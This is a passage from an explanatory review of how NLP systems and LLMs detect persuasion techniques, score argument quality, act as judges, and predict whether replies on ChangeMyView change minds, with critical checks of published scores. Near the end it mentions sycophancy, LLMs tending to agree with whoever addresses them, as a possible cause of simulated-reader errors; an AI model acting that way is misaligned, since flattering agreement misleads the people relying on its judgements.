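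The newest models in this comparison, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. The LLM tests on the 2026 Slavic corpus used models of a similar age or older, mostly small ones. Published results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

LLMs also differ in how readily they apply a label. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini found techniques in conversations more often than expert annotators did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash found them less often. In the news comparison, however, Gemini named about 45% more techniques than the annotators did. The tendency seems to depend on the prompt and the kind of text as much as on the model, so even developers who do no training need some labelled examples to check whether a model labels too much or too little.

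A long list of definitions may be part of the difficulty, and developers have tried splitting it up in several ways. Jose and Greenstadt, who competed in SlavicNLP 2025 as PSAL_NLP, divided the 25 techniques into two groups and wrote a prompt for each. The FactUE team asked 25 separate yes-or-no questions, using definitions that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten. These definitions worked much better than the originals, but the system still came last or second to last in four of the five languages.

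Another approach identifies broad categories first, then the specific techniques within them. In *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles*, Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues (2025) first ask GPT-4o mini which of seven categories an article uses and which passages show them. They then prompt it to choose only among the techniques in those categories. If the first step finds "distraction and misdirection" in a passage, for example, the model chooses among red herring, whataboutism, straw man and obfuscation instead of all 20 techniques. However, the second step can't recover a category that the first step missed.

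The reported gains are very large. On Indian news about a citizenship law, micro F1 rose from 0.30 with a single prompt to 0.73, and on news about farmers' protests it rose from 0.16 to 0.85. There are good reasons to distrust the size of these gains:

- Macro F1 was 0.21 for the citizenship articles and 0.83 for the farmers' articles, where most techniques had five or fewer test examples and some had only one.
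- The same method with two other LLMs gave micro F1 scores of only 0.22 to 0.49.
- Recall over the pooled labels should equal recall averaged with each technique weighted by its frequency, because the two are the same quantity. They match to within 0.002 for every other system, but for the winning one they are 0.73 and 0.77 on one topic and 0.85 and 0.91 on the other.

Going from category to technique is a sensible idea, but Afroz and colleagues have not shown that it more than doubles performance.

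### Competitions and corpora from 2019 to 2026

The table gives the best scores for the main competitions and corpora. Rows marked "history" predate 2025 and show how the field developed, not what systems can do now. The scores don't measure progress over time, because the tasks, labels and languages changed from year to year.

| Year | Task or corpus | Languages and genre | Size | Techniques | Metric and best score | Source |
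|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (history) | NLP4IF-2019, sentence task | English news | 451 articles | 18, merged into yes or no | F1 for presence: 0.62 (third place) | *Understanding BERT Performance in Propaganda Analysis* (2019) |
| 2020 (history) | SemEval-2020 Task 11 | English news | 536 articles, 8,981 spans | 14 | F1 for spans: 0.52; micro F1 for techniques in given spans: 0.62 | Da San Martino and colleagues |
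| 2023 (history) | SemEval-2023 Task 3 | News in nine languages | 26,663 paragraphs for training and development | 23 | Micro F1 for paragraphs: 0.27 (Greek) to 0.55 (Italian) | Hromadka and colleagues |
| 2024 (history) | CheckThat! 2024 Task 3 | News in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Portuguese and Slovene | 12,846 test spans | 23 | Micro F1 for labelled spans: 0.09 to 0.30 | Piskorski and colleagues |
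| 2025 | SlavicNLP 2025 | Debates and social media in Bulgarian, Croatian, Polish, Russian and Slovene | 206 test documents | 25 | F1 for presence: 0.86 to 0.96; macro F1 for techniques: 0.21 to 0.36 | Piskorski and colleagues |
| 2025 | INDI-PROP | Indian news in English | 1,266 articles | 20 | Macro F1 for articles: 0.21 and 0.83 | Afroz and colleagues |
| 2026 | Slavic corpus | Debates in Bulgarian and Polish, social media in Russian | 222 documents, 7,412 spans | 25 | Macro F1 for sentences: 0.07 to 0.24 | Piskorski and colleagues |

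Other competitions have used shorter or more visual material. DIPROMATS, held in 2023 and 2024, covered 15 techniques in more than 21,000 English and Spanish tweets by authorities of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. SemEval competitions in 2021 and 2024 used memes, where the persuasion may lie in the picture or in how it relates to the caption. Two of the 22 techniques on the 2021 list occur only in images. The number of memes grew from 950 in 2021 to more than 10,000 in 2024.

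### Presence is easier, but the scores flatter the systems

SlavicNLP 2025 tested presence detection and technique classification on the same paragraphs. These are the best results, with those of the organisers' baseline, an XLM-RoBERTa model that they fine-tuned without adjusting its settings:

| | Bulgarian | Croatian | Polish | Russian | Slovene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, best F1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
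| Presence, baseline F1 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 25 techniques, best macro F1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 25 techniques, baseline macro F1 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

In detecting whether persuasion techniques were present, the baseline matched the best team in two languages and scored within 0.04 of it in the others. FactUE, the strongest team overall, used GPT-4 to rewrite texts in neutral language with the same meaning, then trained a model on the pairs of original and rewritten texts to separate persuasive style from subject matter. FactUE scored at most 0.02 above the baseline in any language.

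Piskorski and colleagues conclude that detecting whether a paragraph contains a persuasion technique is relatively simple. How easy it is to score well depends on how many paragraphs contain one. If the share is p, a program that always answers "yes" has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). In the Russian test set, 444 of 590 paragraphs contain a technique, which gives this program an F1 of 0.86, just below the winner's 0.87. In Slovene, where only 157 of 487 paragraphs do, it would get 0.49, so the best system's 0.86 is a real improvement. The Croatian score of 0.96 comes from only 74 paragraphs.

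Detecting whether propaganda was present was also harder in 2019, when systems had to judge single sentences. Twenty-five teams entered the sentence task (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection*, 2019). According to *Fine-Tuned Neural Models for Propaganda Detection at the Sentence and Fragment levels* (2019), about a third of the sentences contained propaganda, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 0.50. The third-placed system scored 0.62. Its developers warned that it could misclassify opinion pieces as propaganda and could not distinguish a writer who used a technique from one who quoted it.

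A system can be good at naming persuasion techniques but poor at detecting whether a text contains any. PSAL_NLP, which prompted GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, had the best macro F1 for naming techniques in four of the five languages at SlavicNLP 2025. In detecting persuasion, it came last in four languages and second to last in the fifth. Fine-tuned models learn from examples how much persuasion annotators tend to mark, which helps with detection. A prompted model hasn't had this training, but it can use a definition of a rare technique for which there are few examples. The micro F1 results fit this explanation, since fine-tuned models scored highest in three languages on this measure, which gives common techniques more weight.

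### Why some techniques defeat the systems

The winner of the 2020 technique task scored 0.77 on loaded language but only 0.25 on a merged label for whataboutism, straw man and red herring. Newer systems show a similar gap. When five LLMs checked sentences from the 2026 Slavic corpus for each of the six technique categories, they scored 0.33 to 0.50 on manipulative wording and 0.08 to 0.28 on distraction.

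Models detect some techniques poorly partly because the training data contains few examples of them. The Bulgarian training data had 41 sentences with an appeal to values and 35 with an appeal to authority, and the fine-tuned transformer scored 0 on both. The Polish data had 176 and 71, and the Polish model scored 0.61 on both. The test sets are small (for example, 19 Polish sentences with an appeal to values), but the difference is large. Russian had only about 1,100 training sentences, compared with roughly 3,000 for each of the other languages, and its macro F1 was 0.07.

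Rarity also lowers F1 in a way that more training data would not fix, which explains part of the gap between loaded language and the rarer red herring. For example, a detector might find 80% of the sentences that contain any given technique and wrongly flag 2% of the others. If 300 of 1,000 sentences contain the technique, the detector gets 240 hits, 60 misses and 14 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.87. If only 10 contain it, the same detector gets 8 hits, 2 misses and about 20 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.42.

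Detection also depends on context. The Polish training data had as many sentences with repetition as with an appeal to values (176), yet the model scored only 0.21 on repetition. It classified each sentence separately, without the earlier sentences that would show a slogan was being repeated. Some competitors in 2020 had their programs count how often a passage recurred in the article. Counting doesn't help detect straw man arguments or whataboutism, which depend on the wider debate.

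Longer spans bring a similar problem. Loaded language and name calling had some of the shortest spans in the 2020 corpus, while causal oversimplification, exaggeration and slogans had the longest. The winning system scored 0.51 on slogans, which tend to have a recognisable form, but 0.23 on causal oversimplification, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a technique is to detect. To detect causal oversimplification, a system has to judge the relation between a claimed cause and its effect rather than spot a particular word, and it would need information about other causes the writer left out.

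Giving a model more text is not enough for it to detect every technique reliably. In the comparison by Creanga's team, Gemini 2.5 Flash read whole articles but scored only 0.43 on the merged whataboutism label and 0.29 on false dilemma. People also struggle to identify several of these techniques, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings.

No system at SlavicNLP 2025 reached a micro or macro F1 of 0.5 for techniques, and Piskorski and colleagues judged that performance was below usable levels even for the easier ones. They suggest combining LLMs with hand-written patterns, because many simplifications follow a clear form, such as "either we build this road or the town dies". A pattern could match that sentence, but it would also match "either the bus or the train will get you there". To tell the two apart, a system has to know whether the town has any other options.

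## How do systems score the quality of an argument?

Systems that score argument quality assess how well the reasons in a whole argument support its conclusion. A reader makes a similar judgement when deciding whether "either we build this road or the town dies" is a false dilemma. Some systems first identify the reasons, a task called argument mining.

### Argument mining

An invented passage about the Milltown bypass shows what the task involves:

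> (1) Milltown should reject the bypass. (2) It would bring lorries past the school. (3) In its own study, the council expects 400 a day. (4) Supporters say the high street would be quieter, (5) but most of its traffic is local.

The system divides the text into units, numbered here. It labels each unit as a claim, which the writer wants readers to accept, or a premise, which gives a reason for a claim. A unit can be both, as 2 is. The system then links the units: 2 supports 1, 3 supports 2, 4 attacks 1, and 5 attacks 4. A scoring program can use these links to check whether a claim has any support and whether the writer has answered an objection.

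People often disagree about where one argument ends and the next begins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked two research assistants to count the separate arguments in 50 legal submissions written by LLMs. They reached the same number for only one submission, mainly because one of them split the text more finely. They agreed moderately on what type of argument came first, came last or mattered most (kappa between 0.42 and 0.49). Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did the same task and matched the agreed label for 70% of first arguments but only 50% of main arguments. The model put about half of all main arguments in one category, the purpose of the law, so a program that always answered "purpose" might have done about as well.

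### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and divided quality into three main dimensions:

- Cogency is logical quality. A cogent argument has premises that are worth believing, that bear on the conclusion and that together give enough support for it.
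- Effectiveness is rhetorical quality, meaning success in persuading the target audience. It depends on the writer's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and the order of the points.
- Reasonableness is dialectical quality. A reasonable argument helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable objections.

An argument can do well on one dimension and badly on another. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, and execution violates it. The logic is sound and the wording is clear, but a reader upset by a particular murder may reject the premise that murderers have this right, and so remain unpersuaded. The Milltown leaflet, by contrast, has low cogency but might work very well on parents at the school gate.

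Three of the researchers scored 304 arguments from a debate website, from 1 to 3, on these dimensions, their 11 components and overall quality. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, so they hardly separated the two. Cogent arguments may be more persuasive, or the raters, who were not the target audience, may have guessed at effectiveness from the logic. The corpus can't show which explanation is right because nobody measured how the arguments affected readers.

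Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, counting only whichever two of the three raters agreed best. Wachsmuth and colleagues still consider the corpus suitable for testing systems, because at least two raters gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases, depending on the dimension. But random scoring would produce a majority 78% of the time, since all three scores would differ in only 6 of the 27 possible combinations.

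### Scores and comparisons

As with rated persuasiveness, raters can score arguments one at a time or choose the better of two. Choosing is easier, but it doesn't show whether both arguments are excellent or both are terrible.

The best-known set of comparisons, UKPConvArg1 (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016), has about 16,000 pairs of arguments from debate websites, covering 32 combinations of an issue and a side. Both arguments in a pair take the same side, so raters can't just choose the side they agree with. Crowd workers said which argument was more convincing and why, without guidelines on what "convincing" meant. Habernal and Gurevych then cleaned the data by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. This removes some errors, but it may also remove real differences of taste.

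In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) took 736 pairs of arguments that researchers had scored and checked whether the argument the crowd found more convincing also had the higher score. The rank correlation was 0.64 for overall quality, 0.59 for cogency and 0.38 for emotional appeal, where 1 would be a perfect match. Untrained people and argumentation researchers seem to mean roughly similar things by a good argument. The crowd's reasons also fit the theory. For example, when workers called the losing argument unclear, it usually had a lower score for clarity.

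Crowd workers did less well when they had to apply the theory themselves. The same team paid 102 of them to score the 304 arguments, with ten ratings per argument. On overall quality, the crowd's average agreed with the researchers' average about as well as the researchers agreed with each other (alpha 0.43). On effectiveness, alpha was only 0.13, though a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers raised it to 0.31. Five ratings per argument were too few. When the team split the ten ratings into two groups of five, one group's average agreed with the researchers' on cogency with an alpha of 0.38, and the other's with an alpha of only 0.05.

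IBM researchers used a simpler, yes-or-no question for their largest ranking set, IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, which contains about 30,000 short arguments on 71 topics. They asked crowd workers whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion of the topic. Each argument gets a continuous score based on the share of workers who said yes, with more weight given to reliable workers.

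Persuasive-Pairs, by Pauli and colleagues, measures something narrower, which is how persuasive a text's language is. It contains about 2,700 pairs, each with a short existing text and a version that an LLM rewrote to sound more or less persuasive. Annotators marked which text used more persuasive language and by how much. Because the two versions say much the same thing, the labels mostly reflect wording. A high score on this set is therefore evidence of persuasive style, and an argument with bad reasons could receive one.

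### From comparisons to a ranking

A thousand separate choices do not yet make a ranking. Researchers often produce one with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a positive number, its strength γ. The model assumes that the probability of a reader preferring argument i to argument j is:

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

Suppose 30 readers compare argument A with argument B, and 20 prefer A. Another 30 compare B with argument C, and 20 prefer B. Nobody compares A with C. A program looks for the strengths that make these results most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so C's strength can be set to 1. B's strength must then be 2, because 2/(2 + 1) is the observed two-thirds, and A's must be 4, because 4/(4 + 2) is also two-thirds. The ranking is A, B, C, and the model predicts that A would beat C in 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of comparisons.

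Filling gaps this way greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. The Webis-ArgQuality-20 corpus ranks 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from 13,952 compared pairs, whereas comparing every pair within each topic would have taken about 40,000 comparisons.

The drawback is that the model assumes a single order of strength. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 to 10, every argument has 30 wins and 30 losses. The model then gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, although none of the results was even. If half the readers are parents who all prefer A and half are hauliers who all prefer B, the model also gives A and B equal strength, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

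### Training a model to score arguments

A regression model reads one argument and outputs a number, and training brings that number closer to the average human rating. A pairwise model reads two arguments and outputs the probability that one is better. The two approaches are closely related. If a network gives arguments i and j the scores s_i and s_j, developers can turn the difference into a probability:

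P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with γ = e^s. A developer can therefore train a network on comparisons alone and still get a score for each argument.

On UKPConvArg1, the first models chose the more convincing argument 76% to 78% of the time on topics they had not seen in training. They were much weaker at ranking arguments, and their rankings had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.40 with the human ranking. A fine-tuned transformer later reached a correlation of about 0.5 on the IBM set. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) introduced the first models to predict cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness separately, and examined whether links between these dimensions could help a model predict them.

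### LLMs as judges

Developers can also prompt an LLM to score arguments or choose between them. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on the Webis corpus. For each pair of arguments, a model answered "A", "B" or "tie" on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters given three worked examples, matched the human rater's answer 52.9% of the time, compared with 46.9% for always answering "A".

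Ocampo and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 and describe the agreement as moderate, but the usual reading of kappa doesn't apply here. Their random-guessing program scores 0.286, whereas ordinary kappa would be about 0 for random guesses. The Llama model's ranking is better evidence that it had learned something. Its correlation with the human ranking was 0.48, against 0.12 for always answering "A". Errors on single pairs partly cancel out when each argument appears in many pairs.

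Only one crowd worker labelled each pair in this corpus, so it is hard to say how much better a judge could do. The Llama model's agreement was almost identical on all three dimensions (52.8% to 53.0%), and asking it to think through each dimension's components made no real difference.

Results are similar for legal texts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three LLM judges rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the LLMs agreed with each other far more than the people did (alpha 0.41 against 0.09). Yet each LLM's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). Agreement among LLM judges is therefore poor evidence that their scores are right, since they may share biases.

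Disagreement among the raters partly explains the judges' weak correlations. When agreement among three raters is as low as 0.09, their average score is mostly noise. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, even a judge that always gave the true score would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with that average.

### Does 72% beat 56%?

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent result. They generated thousands of arguments, ranked them with LLM judges and checked one judge, GPT-5 mini, against people. 288 participants each saw ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose one argument from each pair. Each of the 50 pairs received nearly 60 votes. Two participants who saw the same pair agreed only 56% of the time (alpha 0.118), while the LLM agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs.

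The 56% measures how often two people agree with each other, while the 72% measures how often the LLM agrees with the majority of a crowd, whose judgment is more stable than one person's. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the LLM judges persuasiveness much better than a person does. If a share p of readers prefers the more popular argument in a pair, two readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.56 when p is about 0.67. An average participant would therefore agree with the majority on up to 67% of pairs, and the LLM's lead over that participant could be as small as two or three pairs out of 50.

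Bamberger and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They removed one participant at a time and checked whether the LLM or that participant better matched everyone else. The LLM matched them at least as well 84.1% of the time. On this topic, it was a good stand-in for a typical participant, and probably better than one person chosen at random. But an LLM could achieve this just by sharing the most common preferences, because people with unusual tastes match the others less well.

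The check covers one topic, one judge and arguments from one system. It also measures rated persuasiveness, not whether anyone changed their mind about plastics.

Experts don't necessarily agree more than ordinary readers. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two legal arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%, kappa 0.116). Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, and LLM judges also found that model the most persuasive. The LLM judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

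### Length, style and position

LLM judges tend to favour longer texts, so Bamberger and colleagues included length in every model they used to explain the judges' scores. When they tested whether one way of generating arguments beat another, they compared only arguments that differed in length by at most five characters.

However, LLM judges differ in how they respond to more material. In a separate experiment by Suttle and Lillis, LLMs decided 15 difficult appeal cases after reading an argument for each side. One small Qwen model ruled for the side that made more separate arguments in 59% of trials, while a version of Gemini 3 Pro did so in 43%. The number of arguments is not the same as length, but a correction for one judge could make another worse.

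Style is harder to isolate. Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself, giving one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, so legal content makes some difference. They calculate about a 1 in 250 chance of a result this one-sided if the summary had no effect, but this overstates the evidence because the match-ups used only two models' arguments, with four judges reading each model's. The experiment also does not show how much a judge would reward better prose with the same content.

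The order of the arguments has the clearest effect. Two of the models that Ocampo's team tested, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, chose argument B too often whatever the prompt. They still matched the human answer about 40% of the time, because B was the human answer in about 40% of pairs, but their rankings had almost no relation to the human ones. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

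Some of those changes would have happened even without swapping the sides, since an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model repeated its usual verdict when given no arguments. If that share is c, two runs with the sides in the same order would differ in at most 2c(1 − c) of trials. The table compares this limit with the effect of swapping the sides.

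| Judge | Verdicts that changed when the sides swapped | Most that chance variation would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (longer reasoning) | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (longer reasoning) | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) | 26% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 40% |

Chance could account for all the changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, unless reading arguments makes that model much less consistent. GPT-5 nano was no more consistent than a coin toss, which would change the winner half the time. Developers can reduce the problem by asking for each judgement in both orders and recording a tie when the answers conflict. This doubles the number of judgements and does not correct for length or style.

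### Does quality belong to the argument or the audience?

All these tests use human judgements as the standard, but people disagree about what those judgements measure. In 1969, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Wachsmuth's lecture slides, *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, list as unresolved whether quality should depend on how people should argue or on how they actually argue.

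If quality is a property of the argument itself, two raters who give different scores can't both be right. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023) defend a limited version of this view in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*. They argue that even if nobody can say what makes an argument good, we can identify features that make one objectively bad, and they offer eight criteria. For instance, an argument that assumes its own conclusion is circular no matter how many people it convinces.

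*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* takes the opposite view, that quality is unavoidably subjective and several assessments of an argument can be valid. If so, a majority label discards information, and it matters who the raters were. The review found 103 datasets of argument quality, but only 24 included each annotator's own labels. The creators of 45 datasets gave no information about their annotators' backgrounds, so developers who train a system on one of these may be unable to describe the group whose preferences it learns. Only five datasets had annotators selected to balance characteristics such as gender or political views. The creators of three datasets excluded annotators who disagreed too often with the others.

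Wachsmuth's definitions suggest that each side is right about part of quality. Whether a premise supports a conclusion does not depend on who is reading, while effectiveness means success with a particular audience. If raters followed these definitions, they should disagree more about effectiveness than about cogency, unless they had the same audience in mind. But the best-agreeing pairs of raters in the 2017 corpus reached nearly the same alpha on effectiveness (0.45) as on cogency (0.44). The raters probably imagined a similar, fairly reasonable reader, so their agreement is weak evidence of how real audiences differ.

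The right standard therefore depends on the system's purpose. A tool that helps students improve their essays can reasonably use trained raters and score cogency, even if the class would prefer a weaker argument. A campaign choosing a leaflet for Milltown needs Milltown residents' judgements, and it should keep the parents' answers separate from the hauliers'.

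## Can a system predict whether a message will change someone's mind?

To predict whether a message will change someone's mind, a system needs examples in which someone recorded whether a message did so. A panel of Milltown parents couldn't provide this by rating how convincing they find the campaign's leaflet. Many of the available examples come from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where posters award a delta to a reply that changes their view.

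### How ChangeMyView labels persuasion

Posters have to explain their opinion in at least 500 characters. If a reply changes their view, they award it a delta by answering with the character Δ and explaining what changed. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers more than 20,000 of these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. In the busier discussions, about 70% of posters awarded no delta.

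One poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they were not reckless. One reply asked who would define "reckless" and how courts would decide who had caused an accident. Another reply described a driver going 35 mph in the same lane as one who wants to go 65. Both objections are sensible, but only the second received a delta.

A winning reply to one post and a losing reply to another may differ only because one poster was more stubborn. Tan and colleagues therefore paired each winner with a loser from the same discussion, choosing the loser whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. They measured similarity with the Jaccard coefficient:

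J = number of words in both replies / number of words in either reply

If one reply contains "lorries", "school", "noise" and "dust" and the other contains "lorries", "school" and "cost", they share two of the five distinct words, so J is 0.4. Very common words such as "the" don't count. This method produced 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. Random guessing would pick the winner in half of them.

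### What predicted a delta

Choosing the longer opening reply in each pair picked the winning one about 60% of the time. To control for length, Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one. Winning replies still had more links to outside sources and calmer wording.

The best predictor was how much a reply's vocabulary differed from the original post's. Winning replies used more content words that the poster had not used, perhaps because they raised points the poster had not considered. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) that used only the overlap between reply and post chose the winner in 65.1% of the test pairs, compared with 59.6% for a model that used all the words in the reply but not the post. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims, and replacing the poster's words with synonyms would probably not make a reply more persuasive.

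They also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its author would change their mind. Given one author who did and one who did not, their best model ranked the two correctly only 54% of the time. In a pilot study, people did no better than chance at a similar task.

### What a delta leaves out

Everyone who posts on ChangeMyView has agreed that they may be wrong, unlike most people who receive a political leaflet. The forum also discourages "low effort" replies, so training data drawn from it will contain few bare slogans. Posters were most open to changing their minds about subjects such as food and books, and least open about government and sex.

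Timing also affects who gets a delta. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The advantage also held among people new to the forum, so it isn't only due to experienced users replying sooner. A late reply may repeat a point the poster has already credited to someone else.

A missing delta is weak evidence that a reply had no effect, because the poster may not have read the reply or may have changed their view slightly without saying so. A delta can mean anything from a substantial adjustment to a complete reversal.

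### How much depends on the reader

On debate.org, a debate site that has since closed, two users argued for and against a claim, and readers awarded points for the quality of each side's case. Readers also gave their own position before and after the debate, and many listed their politics and religion in their profiles. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, used these records to compare the influence of wording with that of readers' existing beliefs.

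For political debates between a conservative and a liberal, models were used to predict which debater each reader would give more points. A model that used only whether the reader shared each debater's ideology was right 80.4% of the time. The best model based on wording was right 59.6% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy only to 81.8%.

A model that uses only the wording of a debate could not have won this comparison, because it has to make the same prediction for every reader. If six readers prefer the conservative and four prefer the liberal, it can be right about at most six of them. Across these debates, such a model could score at most 75.4%.

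Points are also ratings, and readers may reward the side they already support. Durmus and Cardie came closer to measuring persuasion with debates on religion between an atheist and a Christian. They included only readers who had changed their position, and predicted which debater had convinced them. Predictions based on whether the reader and debater shared a religion were 65.4% accurate, as were predictions based on wording, and the best combination reached 66.4%. Across debates on all subjects, predictions from shared beliefs were only slightly more accurate than those from wording, at 63.0% against 61.0%.

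Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. Their results support this strongly for points but only weakly for changes of mind. They also measured wording fairly crudely, for example by counting exclamation marks and polite phrases. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) reports significantly better results than theirs after adding information about how each argument was built.

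A single persuasiveness score also has limited meaning because readers differ. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) models an argument's general popularity separately from its appeal to a particular audience. Features that strongly predicted one usually did not strongly predict the other, and leaving popularity out of the model reduced accuracy from 62.6% to 60.4%.

### Do large language models predict better?

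An LLM can analyze far more of an argument than a count of shared words captures. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps predict the winning reply in Tan's pairs. They used the six technique categories developed for news, such as distraction and manipulative wording. For each category, an LLM wrote a short analysis of a reply and then scored its persuasiveness from 1 to 10. A small neural network trained on these scores chose the winner. The LLM scored each reply separately because models that saw both at once tended to choose the second, regardless of content.

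With five different LLMs, this method was right on 61.3% to 64.5% of pairs. When asked for one overall score instead, the LLMs were right on 54% to 57% without the original post and 59% to 62% with it, so guiding the analysis helps a little. But the test set appears to be the same 807 pairs on which Tan's word-overlap model scored 65.1%. With that many pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the best LLM system did about as well as a much simpler model from ten years earlier.

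Labruna and colleagues report larger gains in predicting how much people gave to charity after a conversation. Their network's typical error (root mean square) was 4.6, compared with 102 for the better of two plain LLM prompts. Most of this gain may have little to do with analysing persuasion, because the network was trained on real donations, whereas the prompted LLMs had to estimate a normal amount without that data.

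A similar method produced much higher scores on ChangeMyView. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs to rate replies from 1 to 5 on eight features, including how interesting, shareable and truthful they were. They added an estimate of belief change from a model trained on a separate experiment. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, classified the replies as successful or unsuccessful. Its accuracy was about 73% with ratings from two of the LLMs and 82% with ratings from Gemma2. When the same LLMs simply chose the more persuasive reply, they were right 57% to 65% of the time.

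The 82% result may be too high. Hoang and colleagues describe giving the LLM both replies together, "one labeled positive, one negative". This may only describe how they built the pairs, but if the labels were visible in the prompt, the LLM could have given the known winner higher ratings. If the winner always appeared in the same position, the order could also have revealed the answer. Oddly, Gemma2 was the weakest of the three models at choosing the winner directly but produced by far the most useful ratings. Labruna and colleagues also trained a classifier on LLM scores, but rated each reply separately and never got above 65%. Until someone repeats Hoang's experiment with separate ratings and no labels, 65% is a safer estimate of what these methods can do.

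### Putting eight models in the poster's place

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used LLMs as simulated readers. They took 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts from the same ChangeMyView collection. Each pair contained a successful reply, defined as one that won a delta without further discussion, and a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight LLMs each played the poster, read one reply at a time and judged whether it had changed the poster's view.

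Cohen's kappa between the models' decisions and the posters' ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. GLM-4.7, which rejected most replies, shows what such figures mean. Its misses (winning replies that it rejected) made up 30.9% of all its decisions, and its false alarms 13.4%. Half the replies had won a delta, so its decisions on a typical 100 replies would be:

| | GLM-4.7 accepts | GLM-4.7 rejects |
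|---|---|---|
| 50 replies that won a delta | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| 50 replies that did not | 13.4 | 36.6 |

The model is right in 19.1 + 36.6 = 55.7% of cases. It accepts 32.5% of replies and rejects 67.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.325 + 0.5 × 0.675 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore:

κ = (0.557 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.11

When half the replies are winners, chance agreement is 50% however often a model accepts a reply. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 therefore means that it was right 58.9% of the time. If it had to pick the winner in each pair, and tossed a coin whenever it had given both replies the same answer, its average accuracy would be the same. That is close to the 60% that Tan and colleagues got by choosing the longer reply, although their pairs were more closely matched.

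The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted most replies, with 8.0% misses and 37.6% false alarms, but its accuracy (54.4%) was almost the same as GLM-4.7's. Chen and colleagues then asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would change their mind. All eight became harder to convince. Gemini's errors almost reversed, to 38.2% misses and 8.6% false alarms, while its accuracy hardly changed. This may be due to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with whoever is addressing them, which would affect an observer less. Anyone who uses simulated readers to estimate how many people a message will convince could get very different answers by rewording the prompt.

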